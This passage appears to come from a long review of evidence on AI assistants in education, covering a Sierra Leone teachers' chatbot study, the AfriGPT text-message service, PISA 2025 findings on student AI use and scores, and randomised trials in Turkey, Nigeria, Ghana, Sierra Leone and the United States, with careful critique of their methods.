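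About three quarters of the Sierra Leonean results came from the education ministry, which had put online the lesson plans and syllabuses that teachers need. However, 92 per cent of the ministry's results were PDFs laid out for printing, some more than a hundred pages long, and hardly anyone could use them on a cheap phone with a weak signal.

The assistant in this study didn't have these documents, though with them it could in principle have made the material usable by picking out the right paragraph. It ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI model, and its instructions described the teachers as having few resources but didn't mention Sierra Leone. It could draw only on the model's training for anything that depended on the national syllabus. It could still do some things the web couldn't, and teachers asked it for stories set in Sierra Leone with particular characters and morals.

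### How other teachers rated the answers

To test quality, the researchers drew 100 queries at random, and each of the 25 outside teachers rated responses to ten of them. For each query, a rater had a two-in-three chance of seeing the assistant's answer and otherwise saw the text of one of the top five search results. That gives about 250 ratings, only about 80 of them for web pages. The raters could look things up but had to promise not to ask a chatbot.

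Raters marked 10 per cent of the assistant's answers as inaccurate, against 31 per cent of web pages. A gap this large would arise by chance about twice in a hundred such tests, so it is probably real. But the raters' comments show that they used "inaccurate" loosely. Some marked pages down for being off topic or answering only part of the question. For example, one query about the word "effect" brought up a page about "affect". The 31 per cent therefore measures how often a single search result fails as an answer, and the share of pages containing false statements must be lower.

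The researchers confirmed at least three errors among the assistant's 100 answers. In one, it stated that English has no two-letter words and then listed some. A newer model answered all three queries correctly.

They also removed three queries that named people, places or organisations in Sierra Leone, because publishing them could have identified someone. That was proper, but a model trained mostly on foreign text is most likely to make mistakes on questions about local people and places. The ratings are therefore good evidence only about general school subjects.

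The study also did not track what happened in the classroom. A teacher who gets a clear explanation of photosynthesis may teach it better, or may just read it aloud and move on. Björkegren and colleagues have no test scores to distinguish the two. Google DeepMind (2026) has since reported a trial with pupils in Sierra Leone, which a later section covers.

The other large gap is that the records don't cover people outside the programme. In early trials, some teachers struggled to write queries that the assistant could answer usefully, and the training helped. People who find an assistant on their own don't get that training. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) studied a free chatbot available in over 200 countries, but had to exclude a large fraction of users because they had used it fewer than five times.

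### AfriGPT, an assistant without the internet

Anyone in Sierra Leone with a basic phone and a SIM card from the mobile operator Africell can use AfriGPT, an assistant that works by text message and needs only a 2G signal. Africell, which also offers the service in The Gambia and elsewhere, says it is linked to ChatGPT.

Levine reports in *Millions of People Are Using LLMs Who Have Never Googled Anything* that unlimited messages cost $0.44 a month or $0.03 a day. The monthly price is about 1 per cent of the country's economic output per person. Some customers still want to use the service more than they can afford to. Levine describes people who buy a single day every few months and send a great many messages before it runs out.

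Africell can charge so little because it owns the network. Björkegren says a developer has to pay five cents per text, and at that price nine messages would cost more than AfriGPT's monthly subscription. The Center for Global Development has criticised African operators' high mark-ups on texts, and notes that Africell and others have begun to sell their own assistants. A charity that wanted to offer farmers or pupils a better assistant would therefore depend on a phone company with a competing product to carry its texts.

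AfriGPT limits both questions and answers to the 160 characters of a single text message. The average answer in the teachers' study was about five times as long. The pupil who asks about her second dose would get perhaps 30 words, enough to learn that it strengthens the response, but with hardly any room to explain that measles is different. AfriGPT also has no memory of earlier messages, so she can ask what an antibody is, but a follow-up such as "explain that more simply" won't work. This may matter less than it seems, since two thirds of the teachers' WhatsApp queries started a new conversation.

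According to the Oxford Internet Institute, AfriGPT handles over 6,000 interactions a day in Sierra Leone. If an interaction is roughly one question and its answer, the service handles as many questions in a week as the teachers sent in 17 months. It is still a small service. Levine's "millions" refers to all the text-message assistants in Africa and South Asia combined, and he gives no source for the number. He also reports that fewer than half of Sierra Leonean adults own a mobile phone, so most would have to borrow one to use even this assistant.

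Levine and Johanna Barop, both doctoral researchers at Oxford, have an agreement with Africell to study the message records. They have published their plans and expectations, but no results from the records. They expect almost no programming, less use for work than on ChatGPT, and relatively more questions about farming and school, since half the population is under about 19. They expect personal questions to resemble those elsewhere, because people everywhere need help with cooking and break-ups. Africell wrote that a preliminary survey in April 2025 had found "striking patterns" in how AfriGPT users differ from ChatGPT users, but did not describe them.

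Barop and Levine also want to find out whether people use AfriGPT in place of web search, and later to run randomised trials of its effects on learning and skills. To protect privacy, they will begin with messages that they can't link to one another. They should still be able to count the questions about school, but they won't know whether a pupil who got her 30 words on vaccines understood them or had to ask again.

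## Surveys of students across countries

Usage records cover only people who use an assistant, usually one company's. Surveys can also cover people who use none, and can include questions about their schools and homes. The most useful survey of students and AI is part of PISA, the Programme for International Student Assessment, in which the OECD tests 15-year-olds in science, mathematics and reading every few years. According to the OECD, more than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took part in 2025, representing around 33 million. (Economies are places such as Macao and Hong Kong that take part separately from the country they belong to.) The results came out in September 2026.

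Students sit the test without an assistant. They don't revise for it, and it doesn't affect their grades. Their scores are therefore a better guide to what they can do unaided than marks for homework, which an assistant may have written. Students also fill in a questionnaire, which included questions about AI chatbots for the first time in 2025.

### Four questions and an index

PISA asked students how often they use chatbots such as ChatGPT in their schoolwork for four purposes:

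1. to summarise a text they had to read
2. to do preliminary research on a new topic
3. to draft text for a writing assignment
4. "to help me learn"

Students could answer "never or almost never", once or twice a year, once or twice a month, once or twice a week, or every day or almost every day.

The first three purposes are tasks, but the fourth is an aim that students can interpret as they like. A student who asks a chatbot to explain photosynthesis can say that it helps her learn, and so can one who has it write her essay and then reads the result.

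The OECD's *Student school life and beyond*, the chapter of the results that deals with AI, combines the four answers into an index on which a higher value means more frequent use. PISA usually scales its indices so that the OECD average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Country averages on this index range from about −0.8 to 0.6. The index is useful for comparing countries, but it doesn't show what students use AI for. A student who uses a chatbot every day, but only to draft essays, could get much the same value as one who does a little of everything with it.

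On average across OECD countries, 46 per cent of students use AI at least weekly to help them learn, and 14 per cent use it for none of the four purposes. About one in five use it almost daily. These averages give every country equal weight, so Estonia counts for as much as the United States.

### Heavy use outside the rich countries

In Viet Nam, 52 per cent of students use AI to draft assignments at least once a week, according to *PISA 2025*, a commentary on the results by the OECD's director for education (Schleicher, 2026). The share is above 40 per cent in nine other places, including the United Arab Emirates and Singapore but also Mongolia, the Philippines and Thailand. Almost 40 per cent of students in Japan never use AI for schoolwork, compared with 4 per cent in Viet Nam, according to a Bloomberg story in The Star, *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns*.

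PISA's percentages are shares of students, so unlike Anthropic's coursework shares, they measure the level of use for schoolwork. Teenagers in several middle-income countries evidently use assistants for school more often than teenagers in Japan.

The poorest countries are mostly missing again. India, Nigeria and Pakistan do not appear in the results. Sub-Saharan Africa has four entries (Kenya, Mauritius, Rwanda and Zambia), and the OECD's chart of AI use labels only Kenya. PISA also tests only 15-year-olds who are still at school, and in countries where many have left by that age, those who remain tend to be better off.

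### Who scores higher

On average across the OECD, students who don't use AI for summarising, research or drafting score about 20 points higher in PISA science than students who do. Schleicher equates 20 points with roughly a year of learning. PISA scores have a standard deviation of about 100 points, so the gap is around 0.2 standard deviations.

The Star reports a larger gap of 28 points between students who never or almost never draft assignments with AI, who scored 509, and those who do so every day or almost every day, who scored 481. Both scores are adjusted for family background and fall within the range of the OECD's own chart. But the gap applies to only one of the four purposes and compares only the most and least frequent users, so it doesn't show that daily users of AI in general score 28 points lower. The daily drafters' score is also very close to the OECD average of 482 for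 all students, while the non-users' score is well above it.

The pattern is different for students who use AI "to help me learn". Once the OECD takes family background into account, weekly users score about the same as non-users. Students who use AI this way almost daily score lower than non-users, and so do those who use it twice a month or less. Weekly users may be slightly ahead of non-users in the chart, but the OECD's description of the two groups as similar is a safer reading than The Star's claim that weekly users outperform everyone, including non-users.

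### Why the gap is not the effect of AI

PISA questioned and tested each student only once, so it can't show whether students began to score lower after they started using a chatbot or started using one because they were already struggling. Schleicher himself mentions the second possibility, and several details suggest that the gap at least partly reflects which students use AI.

Students who have a chatbot summarise a text once or twice a year score lower in science than those who do so monthly or weekly. If AI summaries caused the lower scores, these rare users would score almost as well as non-users, since two summaries a year can't have much effect on how much science a student learns. Rare users must therefore differ from non-users in some other way. They also report less curiosity than daily users.

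The pattern is similar for digital devices in general. Students who spend up to five hours a day on devices for learning at school score higher than those who spend more. The same is probably true of many other study habits, because students who do something in moderation are often well organised.

The gap also changes direction between countries. Students who regularly draft assignments with AI score 29 points lower than other students in Canada and 36 points lower in New Zealand, although neither country fully met PISA's sampling standards. They score 24 points higher in Thailand and 21 points higher in Macao. This may be because different students use AI in each country, with those who have fallen behind using it in one and ambitious students in another. AI could also conceivably harm learning in Canada and help it in Thailand because teachers set different work, but that explanation is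 more complicated.

Students who use AI almost daily report the most curiosity, whatever they use it for. Students who frequently use it "to help me learn" are more likely than others to say that they seek help when they are stuck. These self-reports have a weakness, because some people tick the high end of every scale, which would make them seem both very curious and very keen on AI.

None of this shows that AI is harmless. A student who has a chatbot do all her summaries gets less practice in reading, and that could well account for some of the 20 points. We can't tell how many from PISA, but the controlled trials covered in the next section are better suited to finding out.

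### Poorer, but with higher scores

Students who use no AI for schoolwork score higher than those who use it, even though non-users more often come from disadvantaged homes and disadvantaged students generally score lower.

Part of the answer is that "non-users" means two different groups. The OECD's finding about disadvantaged homes concerns the 14 per cent of students who use AI for none of the four purposes. The scores are compared separately for each purpose, so a student who revises with a chatbot every evening but writes her own essays counts as a non-user for drafting, though she is not among the 14 per cent.

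Both findings could be true even if the groups were identical. In this invented example, non-users score 25 points higher than users from the same kind of home, but fewer non-users are well off.

| | Non-users | Users | Non-users' lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average score, better-off students | 530 | 505 | 25 |
| Average score, worse-off students | 470 | 445 | 25 |
| Share who are better off | 40% | 60% | |
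| Average score, all students | 494 | 481 | 13 |

Non-users score 13 points higher than users in a simple comparison, and 25 points higher when students from similar homes are compared. The lead grows because non-users here are poorer, which hides part of it in the simple comparison. If PISA's non-users are also poorer, family background can't be the reason they score higher.

The reason may be that non-users include both students who can't use AI and students who prefer not to. For example, a group of 100 non-users might include 30 poor students who have no computer or no data at home and average 440. If the other 70 could use a chatbot but prefer to do their own work, and average 539, the whole group would average 509 despite the poor students' low scores. The OECD suggests that a lack of devices, stable internet or paid tools keeps some disadvantaged students from using AI.

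This explanation is only plausible, because the four questions don't ask students why they don't use AI. The answer would matter to an education ministry, because a ministry that kept AI out of schools on the basis of the high average might overlook the thirty students who never had the choice to use it.

### Heavy-use countries since 2022

Countries where students use AI more tend to have lower science scores. The relationship is fairly weak, with AI use accounting for 16 per cent of the variation in scores between countries. It is also weak evidence of AI's effect on scores, because many of the countries with heavy use are middle-income countries whose scores were low long before chatbots existed.

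Changes since the last PISA are a little more informative, because students took that test in 2022, before ChatGPT was in general use. The table lists the ten places where more than 40 per cent of students draft assignments with AI at least weekly, from the highest share to the lowest.

| | Science score, 2025 | Change in science since 2022 | Change in reading since 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
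| Viet Nam | 457 | not comparable | not comparable |
| United Arab Emirates | 458 | +26 | +15 |
| Mongolia | 424 | +12 | −4 |
| Singapore | 560 | −2 | −8 |
| Türkiye | 494 | +18 | +16 |
| Saudi Arabia | 413 | +23 | +5 |
| Ukraine (17 of 27 regions) | 448 | −1 | −8 |
| Philippines | 373 | +17 | +20 |
| Thailand | 432 | +23 | +13 |
| Macao | 541 | −2 | −9 |
| OECD average | 482 | −3 | −14 |

All nine places with comparable results did better than the OECD average in both subjects. If weekly drafting lowered a student's score by 20 points, and 40 per cent of students did it, the national average would fall by about 8 points, other things being equal. No place in the table lost more than 2 points in science.

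These places also differed in ways other than AI use. Most of the gains came in places that started from low scores, and an improving school system could easily hide a loss of 8 points. The figures don't show that AI raised anyone's score, but they make it hard to argue that AI has already done great damage to science learning where students use it most.

Reading scores fell across the OECD between 2018 and 2025, and the best-off quarter of students lost the most ground. The gap between them and the most disadvantaged quarter narrowed from 88 to 77 points, but this isn't progress, since it came from the best-off students getting worse. Better-off students also use AI more often, and chatbots may have added to the decline, but they can't have started it because it began before they existed. Schleicher points out that another international test recorded falling scores among children aged nine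 and ten between 2016 and 2021, and that these foreshadowed most of the later fall among 15-year-olds.

### High scores with and without AI

Singapore and Japan both rank in the top five in science, but students in Singapore are among the heaviest users of AI for drafting, while Japan has an unusually large share of non-users. Korea scored 526 and Estonia 527, but Korean students use AI more than Estonian students do.

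The OECD suggests that policy explains some of these differences. Korea and Singapore have large national programmes for digital learning, and Singapore's explicitly includes AI tools. Japan and Estonia have less comprehensive policies. Taiwan (Chinese Taipei in PISA) is an exception, because its students use AI relatively little even though it has had a large programme since 2021. With so few countries, one exception weakens the explanation considerably.

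AI use varies less among systems with below-average scores. The OECD hypothesizes that weaker systems adopted AI quickly to make up for their problems. PISA provides little support for this, because its index measures what students do with chatbots, often on their own phones, rather than what their schools have adopted. The high-scoring systems show only that, as of 2025, a country could have excellent results whether or not its teenagers used AI much.

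More equipment doesn't reliably go with better results either. The average OECD school had six computers for every ten students in 2012 and nine in 2025. Within countries, students at schools with more computers per student score no higher in science on average.

### Learning to judge an AI answer

About six in ten students across the OECD say that teachers have asked them in lessons to assess the quality of information from AI. The share ranges from 31 per cent to more than 80 per cent across countries. Of the students who have been asked, 46 per cent say they do it "sometimes", 33 per cent "often" and 22 per cent "very often", so only about a third of all students do it often or very often. More students, around eight in ten, practise assessing online information in general.

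Disadvantaged students are less likely to get this practice. The OECD worries about a new divide in which better-off students learn to question a chatbot's answers while others merely use the chatbot, which would be a gap in skill rather than access.

Lessons in assessing AI answers may help, but the evidence is thin. Among students who use AI at least weekly to help them learn, those who assess AI answers at school score slightly higher than non-users and infrequent users. The Star puts the difference at 13 points among daily users. But according to a note in the OECD's chapter, assessing AI content is not linked to science scores across all students after adjustment for student and school background, while assessing online information is. Some of the 13 points may therefore reflect which students get the lessons, and general practice in weighing sources may matter more than exercises about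 AI.

PISA also asked whether students agree that they should check information from one source against other reliable sources. Across the OECD, 83 per cent agreed. The share was over 90 per cent in Korea and Singapore, and under 70 per cent in Cambodia, Lebanon and Rwanda. Schleicher takes the OECD figure as a sign that most students do check, but the question was about what people ought to do, and a student can agree with it without ever checking a chatbot's answer.

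Only 46 per cent of students both check sources and trust scientific evidence over common sense. Another 37 per cent check sources but trust common sense more, and a chatbot's explanation can sound like common sense even when it is wrong.

### South Africa, West Africa and Papua New Guinea

South Africa is not in the PISA results, but it is in a survey released in October 2026 by Oxford University Press, which publishes textbooks. *Two in Three Learners Use AI Chatbots to Prepare for Exams* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that two thirds of the school learners surveyed in four countries use AI chatbots to prepare for exams. South Africa has the widest gap in devices of the four, so the overall figure can cover very different situations. A learner who revises with a chatbot on her own laptop every night and one who borrows a cousin's phone the evening before the exam would both count as users.

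Christian Basil Omeh, Elias Oupa Mashile and colleagues observed 243 students on robotics courses at ten public universities in West Africa for 17 weeks as they worked with ChatGPT and Gemini, and published the results in *Interactive Learning Environments*. Students who already knew robotics well tended to challenge the assistant's answers and explore more inventive uses, according to 葉 (2026), in *學生用AI成效差很大 跨國研究揭自身能力才是關鍵*, a Chinese-language news report. Students of moderate ability spent most of their effort rewording their prompts to get a more accurate reply.

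The researchers concluded that AI doesn't automatically even out differences in ability, and that teachers should introduce it in a way that suits what each student already knows. This fits the knowledge gap hypothesis, probably because a student needs to know some robotics to notice that an answer about robotics is wrong.

But the news report describes how the students worked, not how much they learned. Rewording a prompt is not necessarily wasted effort, because a student may have to work out what she doesn't understand before she can ask about it. To find out whether the gap in ability grew, the researchers would need test scores from before and after, and ideally a group of similar students without an assistant. Robotics students are also probably more comfortable with technology than most.

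There is even less evidence from many other places. In *AI is already in the classroom*, John and Bizhan (2026) asked seven questions of 77 students in the business and public policy school of the University of Papua New Guinea. These students use AI to find information, summarise readings, draft ideas, improve their writing and apply for jobs, much like students elsewhere. John and Bizhan call the survey preliminary. It can show that some students at the university use AI in these ways, but 77 people from one school, some of them on an executive MBA, can't represent the university's students, let alone young people across the country.

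A bigger sample doesn't necessarily solve this problem. The Digital Education Council, a network of universities and companies, collected more than 45,000 responses from students and teaching staff in 35 countries. Almost 90 per cent of the students use AI in their learning, according to The College Fix's *Nearly 90% of students, 77% of faculty use AI*. That is close to the 86 per cent of 15-year-olds in PISA who use it for at least one purpose. Both figures include students who hardly ever use AI, so they are weak evidence of dependence. A survey about AI may also attract people who are interested in it.

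### What students hope for and fear

British surveys have asked students in more detail how they feel about AI. The *Student Generative Artificial Intelligence Survey 2026* (2026), from the higher education think tank HEPI, found that 49 per cent of UK university students believe AI has improved their experience, mentioning saved time, better understanding and immediate help. A minority believe AI has made their experience worse, and worry about fairness, losing skills, isolation and future jobs. About 15 per cent of students use AI for companionship or advice, or because they are lonely.

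The same students often have both hopes and fears about AI. *New OUP research quizzes the AI-Native Generation on use and attitudes* (Reece, 2025) summarises an earlier Oxford University Press report based on a survey of 2,000 UK pupils aged 13 to 18. Almost all agreed that AI had helped them develop a skill, most often problem solving, but 62 per cent also thought it had had a negative effect. Both answers could be true for the same pupil, who might get better at planning an essay but worse at finishing one without help.

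These opinions come from Britain, where students have good schools, libraries and internet connections, and plenty of help besides an AI assistant. A student with no other help might worry less about losing skills and more about losing the assistant, so the British balance of hopes and fears shouldn't be assumed to hold for students in Kenya or Viet Nam.

### How far to trust what students report

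Students can say quite reliably whether they have used a chatbot, and surveys are the only source here that covers non-users. Surveys are much weaker evidence of whether AI has improved students' work. Coursera, which sells online courses, surveyed more than 4,200 students and educators in several countries, and four in five UK students said their grades had improved since they started using AI, according to FE News. Grades can rise for other reasons as a student goes through university, or because the assistant did some of the work, in which case the student's grades have improved without her learning anything extra.

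Honesty is also a problem in these surveys, because some courses forbid AI. Luckhurst, in *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds*, reported on a survey in which most students said they didn't use AI when it was forbidden. Either most students obey the rules or many of them lie about it, and several readers of the article thought that many lie.

Students who falsely deny using AI can make the gap in scores look smaller or larger. Suppose 600 students use AI and average 480, while 400 don't and average 510, a true gap of 30 points. If 100 typical users deny using it, the supposed non-users average 504 and the gap shrinks to 24. If the 100 who deny it are strong students who average 520, the supposed non-users average 512, the admitted users average 472, and the gap grows to 40. This is less of a problem for PISA than for a survey by a student's own university, because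 PISA answers don't affect students' grades.

Students may also disagree about what they are reporting. In a later Oxford University Press survey of almost 4,000 teenagers, most of them in the UK, 44 per cent considered it cheating to have AI complete all of their homework, and nearly one in five considered it cheating even to ask for tips. Reece (2026), in *Teens divided over AI use for schoolwork finds latest OUP reseach*, adds that only 15 per cent felt they had received enough guidance. Two students who use AI in the same way could well describe it differently, one as "drafting" and the other as "help".

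Researchers could fix some of this by comparing what students report with what they type. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella showed that people will share their full ChatGPT histories if researchers pay them. If a sample of students did the same and also filled in the PISA questionnaire, researchers could see how often students who answered "to help me learn" had asked for an explanation and how often they had asked for a finished essay.

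## Controlled trials of learning with AI assistants

A randomised trial can show whether an assistant itself changes pupils' scores, which PISA could not. The result still depends on what the control group, the pupils without the assistant, did during the trial. If only the pupils with the assistant had extra lessons, those lessons may explain any gain. Pupils also have to take the final test without AI, or their marks will partly reflect what the assistant can do.

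### Turkey: better practice, worse marks

A trial at a large high school in Turkey is the most direct test of learner dependence so far. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial, which involved nearly 1,000 pupils in about 50 classes in the autumn of 2023. Four 90-minute sessions covered about 15 per cent of the term's mathematics, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. In each session, a teacher reviewed material the class had already covered, and pupils then practised and took a test.

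One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, a chat program much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but drew on guidance from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. All three groups had the same practice time, and none could use AI in the test.

KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils with GPT Base solved 48 per cent more practice problems than the control group but scored 17 per cent lower on the test. Pupils with GPT Tutor solved 127 per cent more practice problems than the control group and did about as well on the test. If the control group had solved 40 of 100 practice problems and averaged 60 marks on the test, the GPT Base group would have solved 59 and averaged 50, and the GPT Tutor group would have solved 91 and averaged about 60.

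The GPT Base result is a case of learner dependence. Bastani and colleagues think pupils used the chatbot as a "crutch". But the trial lasted only four sessions, so it shows that pupils learned less from practice during those sessions, not that they lost existing skills or formed a lasting habit.

GPT Tutor largely avoided the harm seen with GPT Base, but its pupils did no better on the test than the control group, despite solving more than twice as many practice problems. GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in both the teachers' guidance and the withheld answers, so the trial can't show which protected pupils. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and its business school led the study, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

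GPT-4 is now an old model, and current ones are much better at mathematics. That might help a pupil who wants an explanation, but it is also more tempting to rely on a chatbot that is nearly always right instead of working problems out.

### Nigeria: six weeks of extra English

The World Bank's trial in Benin City had a more encouraging result. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) evaluated an after-school English programme for pupils of about 15 in nine public schools, with funding from the Mastercard Foundation. The programme offered twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks in June and July 2024. Pupils worked in pairs at a computer with Microsoft Copilot, a free assistant that then ran on GPT-4. Teachers supplied the first prompt for each topic, which told Copilot to act as a tutor, and then walked round the room to keep pupils on task.

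On a paper test afterwards, pupils offered the programme scored 0.24 SD higher in English than the control group. The effect on the whole test was larger, at 0.31 SD, but the test also covered AI and digital skills, where pupils who had spent six weeks at a computer with Copilot had an obvious advantage. The English result is therefore the fairer one. Pupils offered the programme also scored 0.21 SD higher on the school's own end-of-year English exam, which covered much more than the programme did.

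The control group had only its ordinary lessons. The programme offered 18 extra hours of English, and a pupil with the average attendance of 72 per cent would have had about 13. De Simone and colleagues doubt that the extra time with a teacher explains the gain, because tutoring has little effect in large groups and these sessions averaged 30 pupils. Their point about the teachers is reasonable, but 13 hours of reading and writing English would probably help any pupil a little. A third group with the same teachers and the same afternoons, but a textbook instead of Copilot, would have shown how much Copilot added.

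Many pupils also missed the test. Of the 657 pupils offered the programme, 64 per cent took the test, compared with 50 per cent of the 671 in the control group. If the two groups lost different kinds of pupil, the comparison is no longer fully random. De Simone and colleagues checked this by removing either the best or the worst scorers from the group with fewer absences until the two groups had equal response rates. The effect stayed positive in both cases. It depended more on one large school, which supplied a third of the sample. Without that school, the effect on the whole test falls from 0.31 to 0.16 SD and is only borderline significant.

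But the true effect of a well-run programme could be higher than measured, because some teachers let control pupils into the sessions and many pupils had trouble creating accounts in the first weeks. San Martin and Sajid (2025), who check the World Bank's research, reran the code behind *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* and reproduced every result. This rules out errors in running the calculations but doesn't make up for the missing comparison group.

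### Ghana: a tutor with ready-made lessons

Rising Academies, a network of schools, created Rori, a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp. *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of Rori in 11 of the network's schools in Ghana. In five schools, chosen at random, pupils used Rori on a phone for two half-hour sessions a week. The four researchers, one of whom worked for Rising Academies, tested pupils in February and August 2023.

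Rori is only partly generative AI. It has more than 500 short lessons, each with an explanation and practice questions. A pupil who gets stuck receives a hint, then a worked solution. Rori uses language models to help interpret answers typed in ordinary words and to chat about goals and study habits. Most of the teaching comes from a fixed course, so the trial is better evidence for guided practice by phone than for an assistant such as ChatGPT.

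Pupils with Rori improved by 5.13 marks on a 35-mark test and the others by 2.12, a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations. Both groups had the same mathematics lessons and spent the same time at school, but the Rori group used its study periods for an extra hour of mathematics a week. Spending that hour on worksheets might have produced some of the gain. Pupils had the phones they used for Rori only during that hour, so they presumably took the test without it.

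Henkel and colleagues describe the result as highly significant, but their calculation treats the 477 pupils as if they had been randomly assigned individually, when the trial randomly assigned 11 schools. If one or two of the five Rori schools had a good year, for instance because of a new mathematics teacher, the whole group's average would rise. The result is therefore much less certain than it would be if 477 pupils had been assigned individually.

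Rori schools also lost more pupils between the two tests, 30 per cent against 20 per cent, and the pupils who left had lower starting scores. Henkel and colleagues argue that this can't affect the result because they measured each pupil's improvement, but it could if weaker pupils tend to improve more slowly. Rori does have the advantage of a low price, about $5 per pupil a year once a school has phones.

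### Sierra Leone: the same lessons with and without Gemini

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 pupils aged 13 or over in 48 mathematics classes at 12 government-supported schools in Port Loko District, between October and December 2025. Half the classes in each school and year group were randomly assigned to use Guided Learning, a setting in Google's Gemini assistant that asks questions and gives hints, in two of their four weekly mathematics lessons for eight weeks. The other classes had four ordinary lessons a week. Both groups therefore spent the same time on mathematics, so extra lesson time could not explain a difference in their results.

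Each Gemini lesson had four steps:

1. The teacher introduced the topic and what pupils should learn.
2. Pupils worked with Gemini in pairs, one typing and the other taking notes.
3. The class discussed what the pairs had found.
4. The teacher summarised the main points.

Teachers in both groups had the same day of training, and many taught both kinds of class, so it is unlikely that the Gemini classes simply had better teachers. But the Gemini classes also had tablets or computers, pair work and carefully planned lessons, any of which could have helped. Google says the trial tested this whole package and calls the teachers' part essential.

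Gemini classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher at the end of the trial, with a wide 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. Without adjusting for pupils' starting scores, the effect is 0.22 standard deviations and not statistically significant, but the adjustment makes sense because the Gemini classes started slightly behind.

The effect also differed sharply between year groups, at about 0.35 SD in grade 8 and −0.08 SD in grade 7. There were only 16 grade 7 classes, so the negative figure could easily be due to chance. Still, a ministry planning to start with its youngest secondary pupils should know about the difference. Google reports it in an appendix, but the company's announcement, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026), leaves it out.

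The Gates Foundation and Google's charitable arm, Google.org, paid for the trial. Google had an interest in the result, but it registered its analysis plan in advance, and a partner organisation, Fab AI, led the evaluation. A separate consultancy, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and marked the tests without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. Pupils presumably took the tests without Gemini, since they used it only on devices that staff set up for lessons, but the report doesn't describe the exam room.

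Pupils couldn't switch Guided Learning off, and Gemini gave a direct solution in only 2 per cent of its messages. Conversations in which pupils mainly wanted answers accounted for 5 per cent of all messages overall but 25 per cent in the first week, so many pupils evidently tried to get answers before they learned that it wouldn't work. Another Gemini model classified the messages and conversations. A pupil at home can open an ordinary chat and get the answer.

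### Undergraduates with ordinary ChatGPT

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that AI helped learning in a trial with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States, whereas an ordinary chatbot harmed learning in Turkey. Middlebury also funded the study. Students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. Half could use any AI tool and had ChatGPT open, and the rest could use only ordinary sources such as Wikipedia.

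Students allowed to use AI scored higher than those who were not on two tests taken without AI, by 0.28 SD immediately afterwards and 0.21 SD a week later. The first test had only five questions, so the gain was about a third of a question. Their essays were also better, including one they wrote unaided in the second session. Both groups spent about the same time studying, but those with AI spent less of it writing and more reading and searching.

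The two trials may disagree for several reasons. The Middlebury students knew they would be tested and that their payment depended on how well they did, so they had a reason to learn and not just to finish. They were also older, and they needed explanations because the topic was new to them. The Turkish pupils were practising methods they had already met, and copying a solution gives little practice.

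Contractor and Reyes also read the students' ChatGPT conversations. About 61 per cent of AI users mainly asked for help with their own work, 9 per cent (about seven people) had ChatGPT do the work, and 27 per cent did both. Those who had it do the work handed in better essays the first time, but the advantage was gone a week later. This fits the argument about cognitive offloading well, though the group was small and students chose how to use ChatGPT.

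| Trial | Pupils in the results | Time with AI | Did the control group study for as long? | Effect on a test without AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turkey, GPT Base | Nearly 1,000 in all three groups | The practice part of four 90-minute sessions | Yes | 17% lower |
| Turkey, GPT Tutor | As above | As above | Yes | About the same |
| Nigeria, Copilot | About 650 | About 13 hours | No | +0.24 SD (English) |
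| Ghana, Rori | 477 | 1 hour a week, February to August | Not in mathematics | +0.36 SD |
| Sierra Leone, Gemini | 1,423 | About 15 hours | Yes | +0.26 SD |
| United States, ChatGPT | 211 | Up to 35 minutes | Yes | +0.28 SD, then +0.21 SD |

### Stronger pupils gained more

In Sierra Leone, pupils who were already good at mathematics benefited most. Google's estimates imply an effect of 0.25 standard deviations (SD) for a pupil with an average starting score, about 0.45 SD for one who started 1 SD above average, and about 0.06 SD for one who started 1 SD below. On an exam with an SD of 10 marks, the stronger pupil would gain four or five marks and the weaker one about half a mark.

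Google suspects that motivation, digital skills and reading ability hold weaker pupils back. Its own data don't support the explanation about reading, since pupils who read English better at the start didn't gain more from Gemini. But pupils worked in pairs, so a weak reader may have had a partner who could read the screen aloud. Pupils who know little mathematics may also be unable to answer the questions Guided Learning asks in its replies, in which case hints would be a poor substitute for an explanation.

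In the Nigerian programme too, pupils with higher marks beforehand gained more, and so did those from better-off homes, perhaps because some of the poorest had hardly used a computer before. Girls gained more than boys, but the sample included a girls' school that had started well behind the others, so De Simone and colleagues advise caution about this result. Henkel and colleagues don't compare weak and strong pupils in Ghana, where some older pupils got full marks on the first test and had no room to improve. The main results from Turkey are averages for each group.

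The assistants in Nigeria and Sierra Leone tended to help stronger pupils more than weaker ones, as the knowledge gap hypothesis would predict. Both trials gave strong and weak pupils the same access in the same rooms, which suggests that equal access won't close gaps by itself. But these are only two trials, and studies of adults that Contractor and Reyes summarise have mixed results. In one, senior patent lawyers worked better unaided after using an AI drafting assistant, but junior ones didn't. In another, adults with less education kept some of their gains after they stopped using AI. A trial with Kenyan entrepreneurs, covered in a later section, also raises the question of who benefits more, in that case from business advice.

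### How 0.26 SD becomes "1.7 years of learning"

Ghahramani writes that pupils in Sierra Leone made "roughly 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical learning progress" in eight weeks. The World Bank's *From chalkboards to chatbots*, a blog post on the Nigerian trial, claimed nearly two years in six weeks. Both figures come from a simple division:

years of learning = effect in SD ÷ SD that pupils normally gain in a year

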